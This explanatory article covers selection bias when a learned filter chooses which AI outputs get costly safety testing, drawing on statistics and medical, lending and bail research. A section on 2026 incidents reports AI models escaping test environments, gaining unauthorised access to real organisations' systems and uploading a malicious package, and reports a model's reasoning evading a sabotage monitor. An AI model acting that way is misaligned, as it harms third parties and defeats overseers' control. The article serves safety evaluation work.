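# Selection bias when a learned filter decides what gets costly AI safety testing

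## How a learned filter decides what gets tested

AI safety testing checks whether an AI system does dangerous things, such as helping someone plan an attack, encouraging a user in crisis to self-harm, or breaking into computers without permission. The most trustworthy tests are slow and expensive because they require experts to read what the system wrote, or require the system to work through a long task from beginning to end. No developer can afford to run them on everything, so developers often train a cheap model to flag the cases that look dangerous and run the expensive tests on those.

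This arrangement is prone to selection bias, where a conclusion is wrong because of how its sample was chosen. The developer gets verdicts only on the cases the filter selects, then uses those verdicts to judge the filter and train its successor. A dangerous case that the filter passes over gets no verdict, so it never counts against the filter. Few AI safety researchers have studied the problem under this name. Most of the evidence comes from lending, medicine, content moderation and robotics, where people have rationed expensive checks for much longer.

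### The triage loop

A *case* is one unit that a developer could test, such as a single chatbot reply. The *costly test* is the evaluation whose result the developer treats as the true label. The *triage filter* is the learned model that cheaply scores cases and decides which ones get the costly test.

The loop starts with a pool of cases, say one week of a chatbot's outputs. The filter gives each output a score, usually an estimate of the chance that the costly test would find it dangerous. The developer ranks the outputs by score and tests them from the highest down until the budget runs out. If the test is human review and reviewers can read 2,000 outputs a week, the threshold is the score of the 2,000th output. The developer adds the reviewers' verdicts to the training data and retrains the filter before the next week's pool arrives.

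A threshold of this kind depends on the number of reviewers, not on a judgement that the cases below it are safe. If traffic doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the threshold rises, and reviewers no longer see some outputs that they would have seen last week. Cases below the threshold form the *rejected region*, and a dangerous case there is a *miss*. A strict threshold gives these cases no chance of being tested, which violates the condition that statisticians call overlap.

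Developers already screen live traffic in roughly this way. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that summarises the practice at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes a low-compute screen that checks all traffic and a stronger model that judges what the screen flags. In Google's version, the screen flags about 8% of traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 object detector whose first layer used little compute and threw out most of the negative examples.

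### Outputs, scenarios and whole models

Cases vary widely in size. Often a case is an output or a transcript, and the costly test is an expert reading it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to people in serious mental-health situations. Agreement between the clinicians ranged from 71% to 77%, so triage systems simplify when they treat such a verdict as the true label, though they generally have to.

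A case can also be a prompt or a scenario that nobody has run yet. The filter then has to predict from a description what a system would do, and the costly test is to run the case. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes runs of such exercises that each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the bill for 21,730 agent runs, across nine models and nine benchmarks, at about $40,000. That averages under two dollars a run, but one pass of a frontier model over GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives a figure above $2,200 for one pass over a multimodal programming benchmark, and offers a cheap way to predict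 how an agent's run will end so that evaluators can save on full runs.

At the largest scale, each case is a whole model and the costly test is a full suite of evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the cyber tests that its models take before release. These tests began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and now include benchmarks of whether a model can find unknown vulnerabilities in software. Anyone who has many models, or many versions of one model, but can afford to put only a few through such a suite must choose which ones to test.

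### A running example

Suppose a chatbot produces 100,000 outputs in a week. The filter scores all of them and sends 2,000 to expert reviewers, who find 80 dangerous ones. Another 40 dangerous outputs are among the 98,000 that the filter rejected, so the reviewers never see them.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 80 | 1,920 | 2,000 |
| Rejected, never read | 40 | 97,960 | 98,000 |
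| All outputs | 120 | 99,880 | 100,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all cases, tested or not, that are dangerous. Here it is 120 out of 100,000, or 0.12%. *Recall*, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of all dangerous cases that the filter sends to the costly test. Here it is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Both calculations depend on the 40 dangerous cases that the filter did not send to the test. The developer does not have that number, because they know only the first row of the table and the total of the second.

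Of the 2,000 outputs the reviewers read, 80 were dangerous, or 4%. This is the filter's *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are actually dangerous. As an estimate of how common dangerous outputs are among everything the chatbot produces, 4% is 33 times too high, because the filter chose those 2,000 outputs for looking dangerous. The overestimate grows as the filter improves, because a better filter puts more dangerous outputs into the same 2,000.

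The other reading divides the 80 dangerous outputs by all 100,000 outputs and gets 0.08%. This counts every unread output as safe, so the figure is a third too low. It equals prevalence multiplied by recall (0.12% times 67%), so it would be right only if the filter missed nothing, and whether it did is what the developer wants to find out. The error is especially harmful when someone tracks the figure over time. If reviewers find 60 dangerous outputs the following week instead of 80, the figure falls to 0.06%, which looks like an improvement whether the chatbot has become safer or the filter has become worse.

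Using only the tested cases distorts recall even more. The filter selected all 80 of the dangerous outputs that the developer knows about, so the calculation gives a recall of 100%, as it would for any filter that found at least one. If the rejected region contained 400 misses instead of 40, true recall would drop to 17%, but the developer's test results would be the same.

### A miss at Anthropic

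Something close to this happened at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar events, and announced on July 30 that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

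Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident. The company had relied on an AI agent to search because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, but the search did not cover a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. According to Anthropic, staff identified that set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The missed incident came from January, whereas the July announcement had dated the earliest incidents to April. Counted in incidents, the first search had a recall of at most 75%, and the transcripts it covered could not have revealed the gap. The parallel with the triage loop is only partial, because the searcher was an AI agent that had not been trained on earlier verdicts.

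Anthropic then extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. How reassuring this is depends on whether the first stage missed any incidents in the other 470 million or so transcripts, which Claude did not review. The result is probably more reassuring than if a learned score had chosen the transcripts, because an attack across the internet can hardly take place without an address appearing somewhere in the transcript. A filter trained on past incidents flags transcripts that resemble those incidents, and a new kind of attack may not.

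The same investigation suggests that the cases a filter misses aren't necessarily mild. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught every incident that the company studied in depth except the one it considers most concerning, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. In the running example, the 40 outputs that the reviewers didn't see may likewise differ in kind from the 80 that they did, and they may be worse.

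### What the verdicts are for

Developers use verdicts to find dangerous cases, train the filter and estimate prevalence. Each purpose calls for a different sample, so a developer who draws one sample for all three will do badly at at least one of them.

The best way to find dangerous outputs is to review those the filter scores highest. In the running example, the filter's 2,000 picks contain 80 dangerous outputs, while 2,000 outputs drawn at random would contain 2.4 on average. Reviewing a low-scoring output is unlikely to stop harm, so someone whose only job is to stop harm this week should review the filter's picks.

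Estimating the prevalence of dangerous outputs requires a sample in which each output had a known chance of selection. The simplest is a random draw. It doesn't favor outputs that look dangerous, so the share of dangerous outputs in it is a fair estimate of the share in the whole pool. When dangerous outputs are rare, this method is expensive because it requires testing a large sample. If the prevalence is 0.12%, a random draw of 2,000 outputs has about a 9% chance of containing no dangerous ones.

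The most useful cases for training the filter are those it is unsure about, plus some it confidently scores as safe, because testing the latter is the only way to find its confident misses. The top 2,000 scores supply 1,920 false alarms and 80 real cases. A filter can learn from these to tell the two apart among outputs that already look suspicious, but it learns nothing about what the 40 misses have in common. If the developer also adds the rejected outputs to the training data with the label "safe", following the 0.08% reading, the filter learns that outputs like those 40 are harmless.

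OpenAI's mental-health work shows how much the samples can differ. On a set of more than 1,000 challenging conversations, the previous GPT-5 model complied with the company's policy only 27% of the time, while its successor complied 92% of the time. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so the 27% figure does not mean that the older model failed 73% of distressed users. According to an addendum to the model's safety documentation, OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models were falling short. Part of the gap between 27% and 92% may therefore also come from selection, since the cases were picked for the old models' failures and not the new one's. OpenAI gives separate estimates of frequency from real traffic. Some auditors deliberately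 draw both kinds of sample. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read suspicious conversations from a mental-health chatbot and another 600 drawn at random.

### Evidence from other fields

Machine learning researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that an outcome is known only where an earlier decision allowed someone to observe it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that diagnostic medicine has long studied a closely related problem, verification bias. The literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found selective labels in areas including medical diagnosis, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit, financial auditing, wildlife conservation and content moderation. AI safety testing is not among the areas listed, though the paper does not claim that its list is complete.

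Learned triage can fail badly in these fields even when many institutions rely on it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening condition. In an external validation, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Outsiders could measure this because sepsis usually becomes apparent whether or not an alert has sounded, whereas a developer may never learn of a dangerous chatbot reply that nobody reads.

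Results from hospitals and banks do not carry over to AI testing unchanged, mainly because harmful replies are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. Among users active in a given week, the figures are 0.07% and 0.15%. Replies in these situations could do harm, but only a fraction of them do. If one case in ten were dangerous, a random sample of 500 would contain about 50 dangerous cases. At the running example's rate of 0.12%, finding 50 would take more than 41,000 reviews. A statistical correction that works well on loan defaults can therefore have almost no dangerous cases to learn from in AI testing.

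AI testing is the easier problem in another respect. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody will ever learn whether that person would have come back to court if released. A rejected transcript can still go to a reviewer later at the usual price, but only if someone kept it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting that switched off blocking for outside contractors also switched off logging, so the system neither recorded flagged exchanges nor passed them to reviewers. The raw transcripts had survived, so Anthropic could later run one of its models over them.

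The systems under test also keep changing, so old test results become less useful. In a test Anthropic built by recreating parts of its security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%, though Anthropic is unsure how far to trust the set-up. A prevalence figure from one version can be badly wrong for the next, and a filter trained on the old version's failures may rely on the wrong signs. New versions are also arriving faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as quickly as it did a year ago.

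## What tested cases alone can and cannot show

Even if the system under test never changed, a developer could answer only some questions from a triage loop's verdicts, no matter how many it collected. Which ones depends on how the developer chose the cases to test.

### Selective labels and verification bias

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe the problem in machine learning, using bail as an example. Courts observe outcomes only for the defendants whom a judge released, and those defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

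Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, put this into symbols. In slightly simplified form, each case has recorded features X, a true label Y and a decision D, and the dataset contains Y only if D = 1. For a chatbot output, X is the text and whatever else the developer logged. Y is 1 if an expert reviewer would find the output dangerous and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if the filter sends the output to a reviewer.

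The developer wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an output with features X is dangerous. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that a model trained on the reviewers' verdicts instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance that such an output is dangerous given that it went to review. Much of the theory concerns when the two are equal.

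Researchers still treat this as an open problem in evaluating AI. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses AI systems that might help judges, doctors or lenders, where the only data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. Labels go missing there in the same way as in safety testing.

Verification bias, the medical counterpart, can arise when researchers check a cheap test against a definitive one such as a biopsy. If doctors mostly biopsy patients whose cheap test was positive, the comparison leaves out most of the sick patients whom the cheap test wrongly cleared, and the test looks more sensitive than it is. Begg and Greenes published an early correction in 1983. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes their method as using two disease rates, one among biopsied patients with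 a positive result and one among those with a negative result. The method therefore works only if doctors biopsied at least some patients with negative results. In the running example, no rejected output went to a reviewer, so the second rate would be zero divided by zero.

Precision, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is safer. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, it stays unbiased as long as the initial test's result alone decided who got the definitive test. That is why the 4% figure in the running example is correct for the filter's picks. If doctors also used other information about the patient to decide whom to test, precision is biased too.

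### Selection at random, on the record and off it

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates in the Presence of Label Selection*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) sort selection into three kinds, named with terms from the statistics of missing data.

Selection is "completely at random" if something like a coin flip decides which cases get tested. Tested and untested cases then differ only by chance, so any figure from the tested cases is a fair estimate for the whole pool, though less precise than testing every case would give.

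Selection is called "at random" if it depends only on recorded features. For example, a developer might test a random half of the outputs that mention medication and a random tenth of the rest. Outputs that mention medication are then overrepresented among the tested cases, but within each group the tested outputs are still typical of the untested ones. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X). Weighting the tested cases can then remove the bias.

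Selection is "not at random" if it depends on the label itself or on unrecorded information that bears on the label. Suppose a moderator sends a bland-looking conversation to review because the user's sister phoned the support line. If nobody logs such calls, the bland-looking conversations that reach reviewers will be more dangerous than those that don't, and the dataset will not show the difference. Statisticians call a hidden influence on both the decision and the outcome an unobserved confounder.

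### A threshold hides nothing and still fails

By this classification, a triage filter with a fixed threshold falls into the manageable middle category. It computes a score from recorded features and compares it with a known threshold, so the record fully explains every decision, which can't be said of a judge's decisions. Once X is known, Y has no further influence on D.

But correcting for selection also requires overlap, which means that every kind of case has some chance of being tested. Chen and colleagues write this condition as P(D = 1 | X) > 0 for practically every X, where X includes any features that influenced the decision but are missing from the data. A fixed threshold violates it because the chance of testing is 1 above the threshold and 0 below. The equation that makes "at random" selection manageable then holds only for features that occur above the threshold. Below it, P(Y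 = 1 | X, D = 1) is undefined because no case with those features has D = 1. A model trained on the verdicts will still produce a number for such a case, but only by extrapolation, which De-Arteaga and colleagues warn may not be correct.

They argue that overlap usually fails under selective labels because the person or model making the decision is trying to predict the outcome that the decision may hide. The easier a case is to dismiss, the more likely it is to go without a label. Rules can have the same effect. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, and nobody can observe what an ineligible defendant would have done on release.

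Human discretion can therefore break both conditions, because judges react to things that the file omits and always make the same decision about some kinds of defendant. But judges often disagree with each other, so a defendant jailed by one might have gone free under another. Chen and colleagues use that variation to learn about defendants whose outcomes are missing. They consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong, and without those assumptions their method gives a range. A single filter with a single threshold has no such variation, because it always makes the same decision about the same output.

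### Two worlds with the same verdicts

In the running example, the filter sends 2,000 outputs to reviewers, who find 80 dangerous ones. Suppose that none of the 98,000 rejected outputs is dangerous in one case, and that all of them are in another. The developer would have the same texts, scores and verdicts in both cases, so any statistical procedure applied to those data would give the same answer. The true prevalence of dangerous outputs is 0.08% in the first case and 98.08% in the second, so that answer must be wrong in at least one of them.

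The extreme numbers make the argument vivid, but it works for any two numbers of misses.

| Misses among the 98,000 rejected | Dangerous cases among the 2,000 tested | Prevalence | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 40 | 80 | 0.12% | 67% |
| 980 | 80 | 1.06% | 7.5% |
| 98,000 | 80 | 98.08% | 0.08% |

To say more about the rejected cases, the developer needs something from outside the data, such as an assumption about how danger below the filter's threshold relates to danger above it. Any model that predicts outcomes for the rejected cases relies on such an assumption, even if nobody has written it down.

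The same reasoning gives an exact range. Prevalence is a weighted average of the danger rate among tested cases and the danger rate among rejected ones:

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1) × P(D = 1) + P(Y = 1 | D = 0) × P(D = 0)

The developer knows three of the four quantities on the right. If q is the unknown danger rate in the rejected region, prevalence in the running example is 0.04 × 0.02 + q × 0.98, or 0.0008 + 0.98q. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, prevalence can be anything from 0.08% to 98.08%. Economists call these worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. Chen and colleagues extend his 1990 work to data from several decision-makers.

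The range is always as wide as the untested share of the pool, here 98 percentage points. Collecting more weeks of verdicts at the same threshold would make the estimated 4% danger rate among the filter's picks more precise, but it would not narrow the range for prevalence. Doubling the number of reviews to 4,000 a week would still leave the range 96 points wide.

Nobody running a chatbot believes that 98% of its rejected outputs are dangerous, and the developer will have good informal reasons to think the true figure is near the bottom of the range. The bounds are useful because they show that this confidence comes mostly from those reasons rather than from the verdicts.

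### If danger falls with the score

The range shrinks a great deal under the natural assumption that outputs with lower scores are no more likely to be dangerous than outputs with higher scores. The filter may be badly calibrated, as long as it puts groups of outputs in the right order.

Suppose 5 of the 500 lowest-scoring tested outputs, those nearest the threshold, were dangerous, a rate of 1%. Under the assumption, the danger rate among the rejected outputs is also at most 1%, so there are at most 980 misses. Prevalence is then at most 0.08% + 0.98 × 1%, or 1.06%. This lowers the upper limit from 98.08% to 1.06% with no additional reviews.

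This bound is still loose. The true prevalence in the example is 0.12%, and a ceiling of 980 misses guarantees only that recall is at least 7.5%. The 1% is also an estimate, based on five dangerous outputs. The upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval is about 2.3%, which would raise the ceiling on prevalence to slightly above 2.3%. Using a narrower band of scores near the threshold could lower the ceiling but would leave even fewer dangerous outputs to count.

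More seriously, a new kind of failure can break the assumption. Suppose the chatbot starts giving dangerous dosing advice inside cheerful recipes. The filter's training examples included no dangerous recipes, so it scores these outputs near zero. If there are 2,000 of them a week, all in the rejected region, prevalence is at least 2.08%, about twice the supposed ceiling. The tested outputs near the threshold still show a danger rate of 1%, because the recipes score far below it.

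A developer might check the assumption by plotting the danger rate against the score among tested outputs. A steady upward slope would be some evidence that the filter ranks outputs correctly above the threshold, but the recipes would not change that slope because they score below the threshold. Only testing outputs below the threshold, such as a random sample of rejected ones, could reveal the problem.

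### Recall that looks too good

When calculated from tested cases alone, some of the measures developers use to judge a filter come out too high and others too low. Suppose a developer considers cutting costs with a stricter threshold that would send only the top 1,000 outputs to review. Of the 80 dangerous outputs identified in last week's reviews, 70 scored above the new threshold, so the apparent recall is 87.5%. But there were 120 dangerous outputs in all, so the true recall is 70 out of 120, or 58%.

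The error goes the other way for specificity, the share of safe cases that a filter correctly leaves alone. Of the 1,920 safe outputs that reviewers read, 990 fall below the stricter threshold, which suggests a specificity of 52%. The true figure among all 99,880 safe outputs is 99.1%. The estimate is too low because it leaves out the vast majority of safe outputs, which the filter never sent to reviewers. Precision is correct, at 70 out of 1,000, because reviewers judged every output above the stricter threshold.

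Cook (2017), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, proved that this pattern is general. When a classifier has chosen its own test cases, those cases overstate its sensitivity (recall) and understate its specificity at any fixed threshold stricter than the one used for selection. Cook's examples, which closely resemble a triage loop, are insurers that investigate only suspicious claims and a tax authority that audits only the returns its model flags.

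Researchers often avoid picking one threshold by using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how sensitivity trades off against specificity as the threshold moves. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is no better than chance. Cook showed that the two errors don't cancel out along the curve. If the classifier's score and the underlying tendency to be positive follow a bivariate normal distribution, a standard bell-shaped model of two related quantities, then selection by the classifier's own score lowers every interior point of its curve. The filter has removed the easy negatives, so the curve is computed only from cases that looked suspicious.

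Cook also showed this with 4,898 white wines rated by experts. A classifier learned to predict from eleven chemical measurements whether a wine was good, meaning a score of six or more out of ten. On all 1,665 wines held back for testing, its AUC was 0.83. Cook then supposed that the experts had time to taste only the half that the classifier rated highest. On that half, the AUC was 0.60. Assuming the bivariate normal distribution, Cook estimated from the selected half that the AUC on all the test wines was 0.81.

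When a different classifier chooses the test cases, the measured AUC can be too high or too low. In Cook's simulations, a strong classifier had an AUC of 0.830 on random samples. Its measured AUC rose to 0.936 when an equally strong but unrelated classifier had picked the cases, and fell to 0.683 when the selecting classifier was strong and its scores were correlated with those of the one under evaluation. The correction brought these figures to 0.854 and 0.779. It therefore helped in both cases, but its estimate was still well short in the correlated case, which more closely resembles AI triage because successive filters there learn from much the same data. AI triage is also more selective than the wine experiment, testing 2% of the pool instead of half, and the assumption of a bell-shaped distribution that corrected the wine estimate would be hard to defend for dangerous outputs of several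 unrelated kinds.

### Good filters that seem to decay

In simulations of 10,000 patients, Corbin and colleagues knew every outcome and could hide some of them in different ways. They gave the model the exact formula that generated the outcomes, so any apparent flaw had to come from selection. The model's true AUC was 0.84. It appeared to be 0.68 when outcomes were more likely to be known for patients near the model's decision boundary, whose outcomes were hardest to predict, and 0.91 when they were more likely to be known for patients whose outcomes were easy to predict.

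The simulations also show that the way cases are selected affects which measures are wrong. When selection depended on recorded features, AUC and sensitivity were wrong but calibration was right, meaning that about 30% of patients given a 30% risk had the outcome. When selection depended only on the outcome itself, AUC and sensitivity were right but calibration was wrong, and precision, which was actually 0.75, was measured as 0.61 or 0.86 depending on which outcome was more visible. A triage filter selects on recorded features, so its developer may correctly find that scores above the threshold are well calibrated, then wrongly take this as evidence about the scores below it.

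The same authors also trained three models on Stanford patient records to predict the results of common blood tests: hematocrit, sodium and troponin I, a marker of heart damage. For each test they used 60,000 orders from 2015 to 2020 and kept the last year for evaluation. They then simulated an alert, meant to save hospitals money, that advises doctors not to order a test when the model is very sure of the result. If doctors always follow the advice, the chance of observing the result in those cases is zero, so overlap fails again.

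The models' AUC on the remaining tests was up to 20% too low. A hospital that monitored the system this way would see performance appear to drop after launch and might scrap a model that was working as intended. Corbin and colleagues recovered the true figures by withholding some alerts at random and weighting the results.

An AI developer could make the same mistake when comparing a filter's AUC before and after it starts choosing which cases get tested. The blood-test system removes cases at both ends, those almost certain to be normal or abnormal, whereas a triage filter removes only the apparently safe ones. Cook's theorem covers selection at one end and also predicts a drop in AUC, but the size of the drop in a hospital is little guide to its size for a chatbot.

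Ordinary validation, which uses held-out tested cases, will not catch errors in the rejected region, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found with records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which calls to investigate, and only investigated calls can show whether the authorities later placed the child outside the home. The researchers altered the data so that staff dismissed every call unless it looked very likely to merit investigation, and were right each time. A model trained only on the investigated calls overestimated the risk in the dismissed ones, and this error appeared only when the evaluation included the dismissed calls. Underestimating risk matters more for AI safety, but held-out tested cases cannot reveal either kind of error in the rejected region.

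### When the ranking reverses

A filter that works well on tested cases might be useless, or worse than useless, on untested ones. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* reports an example from emergency medicine. Doctors confirm acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, by inserting a catheter, but only in patients they already suspect of having it. The researchers further trained three large models, already pretrained on electrocardiograms (ECGs), on catheterised patients from one urban hospital to predict who would need a stent or bypass within 10 days. The hospital's data covered 2,437 visits with catheterisation and 65,854 visits with neither a catheter nor a stress test.

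Among catheterised patients, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.740 to 0.770. Nobody knew the state of the untested patients' arteries, so for them the researchers used major adverse cardiovascular events within 30 days as a substitute outcome. The AUCs for this group ranged from 0.381 to 0.478. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with higher risk scores were less likely to have such an event.

When a patient with a normal-looking ECG got a catheter, something else had usually alarmed the doctor, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal-looking ECGs were therefore unusually sick, and the model learned to associate a normal ECG with disease. Among untested patients, nothing else had alarmed the doctor, so a normal ECG meant, as it usually does, that disease was unlikely.

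The change of outcome may account for part of the drop, since not every missed case leads to such an event and other illnesses can cause one, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. The researchers trained further models on a second dataset, from Chongqing in China, in which every patient had undergone angiography. Models trained to recognise three categories of heart attack predicted the 30-day events among the same untested patients with AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG, had an AUC of 0.310, meaning that it usually gave patients who suffered an event lower scores than those who did not. Events occurred in 34.3% of the tenth of untested patients with this model's lowest scores, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with its highest.

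In a simulation where 70% of the disease was invisible to the model, the AUC among untested patients fell to 0.38, below the 0.5 expected by chance, as testing moved from random to fully targeted. The targeted policy favoured patients with a hidden clinical sign and, among the rest, those whose recorded input looked riskier. Weighting by the true selection probabilities, which account for the hidden signs, prevented this reversal, but weighting by the recorded inputs did not.

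A strict threshold on a recorded score can't produce this reversal, because no hidden information affects which cases are selected. The risk arises when verdicts also come from other channels. A bland transcript might reach a reviewer only because a user complained or a colleague passed it on. If the developer mixes those verdicts with verdicts on cases the filter picked, the next filter could learn that bland transcripts are dangerous. This is an inference from the medical result, which is about patients. Logging why each case went to review would be an easy precaution, since it would make the complaint a recorded feature.

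### Neighbouring problems

Class imbalance, meaning that one kind of case is much rarer than the other, usually accompanies selective labels in AI testing. Testing all 100,000 outputs would eliminate the selective labels but leave the imbalance. Training a filter would still be awkward because only 120 outputs would be dangerous, but the developer could measure the filter's recall directly. The usual remedy for imbalance is to give the rare examples more weight in training. This increases the influence of the 80 dangerous outputs the filter has already found, but adds no information about the other 40.

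Label noise means that some verdicts are wrong. A second reviewer can reduce it, but re-reading the same 2,000 outputs doesn't supply missing verdicts. If a developer records every rejected output as safe, the missing verdicts also create label noise, because the 40 misses become wrong labels. All of these errors are on dangerous outputs that the filter was already bad at recognising.

Some classifiers abstain when they are unsure and pass the case to a human. They resemble a triage filter, and the same software might do both jobs, but they depend on a fair estimate of their own reliability. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that methods for learning when to defer to a human don't transfer directly to selective labels, because nobody can measure how accurate the model or the human is on the unlabelled cases. If a triage filter is wrongly confident that an output is safe, the reviewer who could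 have corrected the mistake doesn't see that output.

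## Retraining on the filter's own selections, and exploration as the remedy

Retraining the filter every week may not correct its mistakes, even though 2,000 reviews a week add 104,000 verdicts a year to the training set. Every verdict concerns an output that some version of the filter selected. Once a version stops selecting a certain kind of output, its successor gets no new verdicts on that kind. Machine learning researchers call this one-sided feedback, because a learner's predictions are checked only on the cases it accepts.

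### How a blind spot survives retraining

Suppose the chatbot starts giving advice on combining medicines, and 10% of these outputs are dangerous. The filter keeps a danger estimate for each kind of output and selects that kind for review only if the estimate exceeds 5%. Reviewers begin by reading 20 of the new outputs. There is a 12% chance (0.9 to the power 20) that all 20 are safe. If they are, the estimate is zero and the filter stops selecting outputs of this kind. The estimate then stays at zero however often the developer retrains, because no more of these outputs are reviewed.

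There is also a 27% chance that exactly one of the 20 is dangerous. The estimate is then exactly 5%, which doesn't exceed the threshold either. Adding this to the 12% gives the filter a 39% chance of dropping the kind after the first 20 tests. If it does, and the chatbot produces 500 of these outputs a week, 50 dangerous ones go unread every week.

An unlucky early sample does much less damage when it makes outputs look too dangerous. Suppose that only 1% of another kind of output is dangerous, but two of the first 20 reviewed are. The estimate is 10%, so reviewers keep reading these outputs, and their verdicts lower the estimate until it falls below the threshold. Because only overestimates of danger lead to the tests that correct them, most of the errors left after many rounds of retraining will be underestimates.

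A real filter scores all text with one shared model instead of keeping a separate tally for each kind, so verdicts on other outputs can change the score of a kind that reviewers no longer see. This helps if the signs of danger in the medicine advice also appear in outputs above the threshold. Otherwise, the score may drift in either direction, and reviewers will have no verdicts to check it against.

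### Why a greedy learner can get stuck

In *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) proved that this can happen to a standard statistical model even with unlimited data. Their motivating examples include lending and hiring. They study a greedy learner, which refits its model to all the labels it has seen and then accepts exactly the cases the model places above a cutoff. A triage filter with a fixed threshold works the same way, except that it sends those cases to the costly test instead of accepting them.

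In their setup, each case has a list of features x and an outcome y = μ(xᵀβ\*) + ε, where β\* is a list of unknown weights, μ is a known increasing function that converts the weighted sum of the features into an expected outcome, and ε is random noise. The right decision is to accept a case if its expected outcome is above the cutoff c. The loss is the distance between the expected outcome and c for a wrong decision, and zero for a right one.

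In Theorem 1's population, a tenth of the cases share one feature vector, v. All the other cases are orthogonal to v, so their labels carry no information about it. The learner starts with labels for n randomly drawn cases, n′ of which are copies of v. The true expected outcome for v is c + τ, so the learner should accept it, but the margin τ is small, at most 1/√n′.

No other case provides information about v, so the model's estimate for v is the average of the n′ noisy labels. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so this average has a standard deviation of 1/√n′ around the true value. The true value is at most one standard deviation above the cutoff, so the estimate falls below the cutoff at least 16% of the time. (The proof needs only 10%.) When it does, the learner rejects v and receives no more labels for it, so it never revises the estimate. It then loses τ each time v appears,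 which is in a tenth of all rounds. The expected total loss after T rounds is therefore at least a constant multiple of (T − n)τ. This grows in proportion to time, so the average loss per round never shrinks towards zero.

The theorem covers only groups close to the cutoff. With 100 initial labels for v, for example, τ can be at most a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, so each error is small. A group far above the cutoff would very rarely have an unlucky start. If half of the medicine outputs were dangerous, the chance of 20 safe verdicts in a row would be about one in a million.

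That is reassuring only if that kind of output gets its first 20 tests. The learner in the theorem starts with a random sample that includes v, but outputs like the recipes with dangerous dosing advice get no tests, and this is probably how the worst blind spots in AI testing arise.

### A fixed random share

The simplest remedy is exploration, which means testing some cases the filter expects to be safe to learn about them. A developer can reserve a fixed share of the budget for cases drawn at random from the rejected region, which restores overlap. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) use university admissions, where only admitted students get grades, to explain why this matters. A strict cutoff is the best policy if the labels come from a representative sample, but earlier work by Kilbertus and colleagues showed that if the labels come from past admissions,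 the policy has to leave every applicant some chance of admission.

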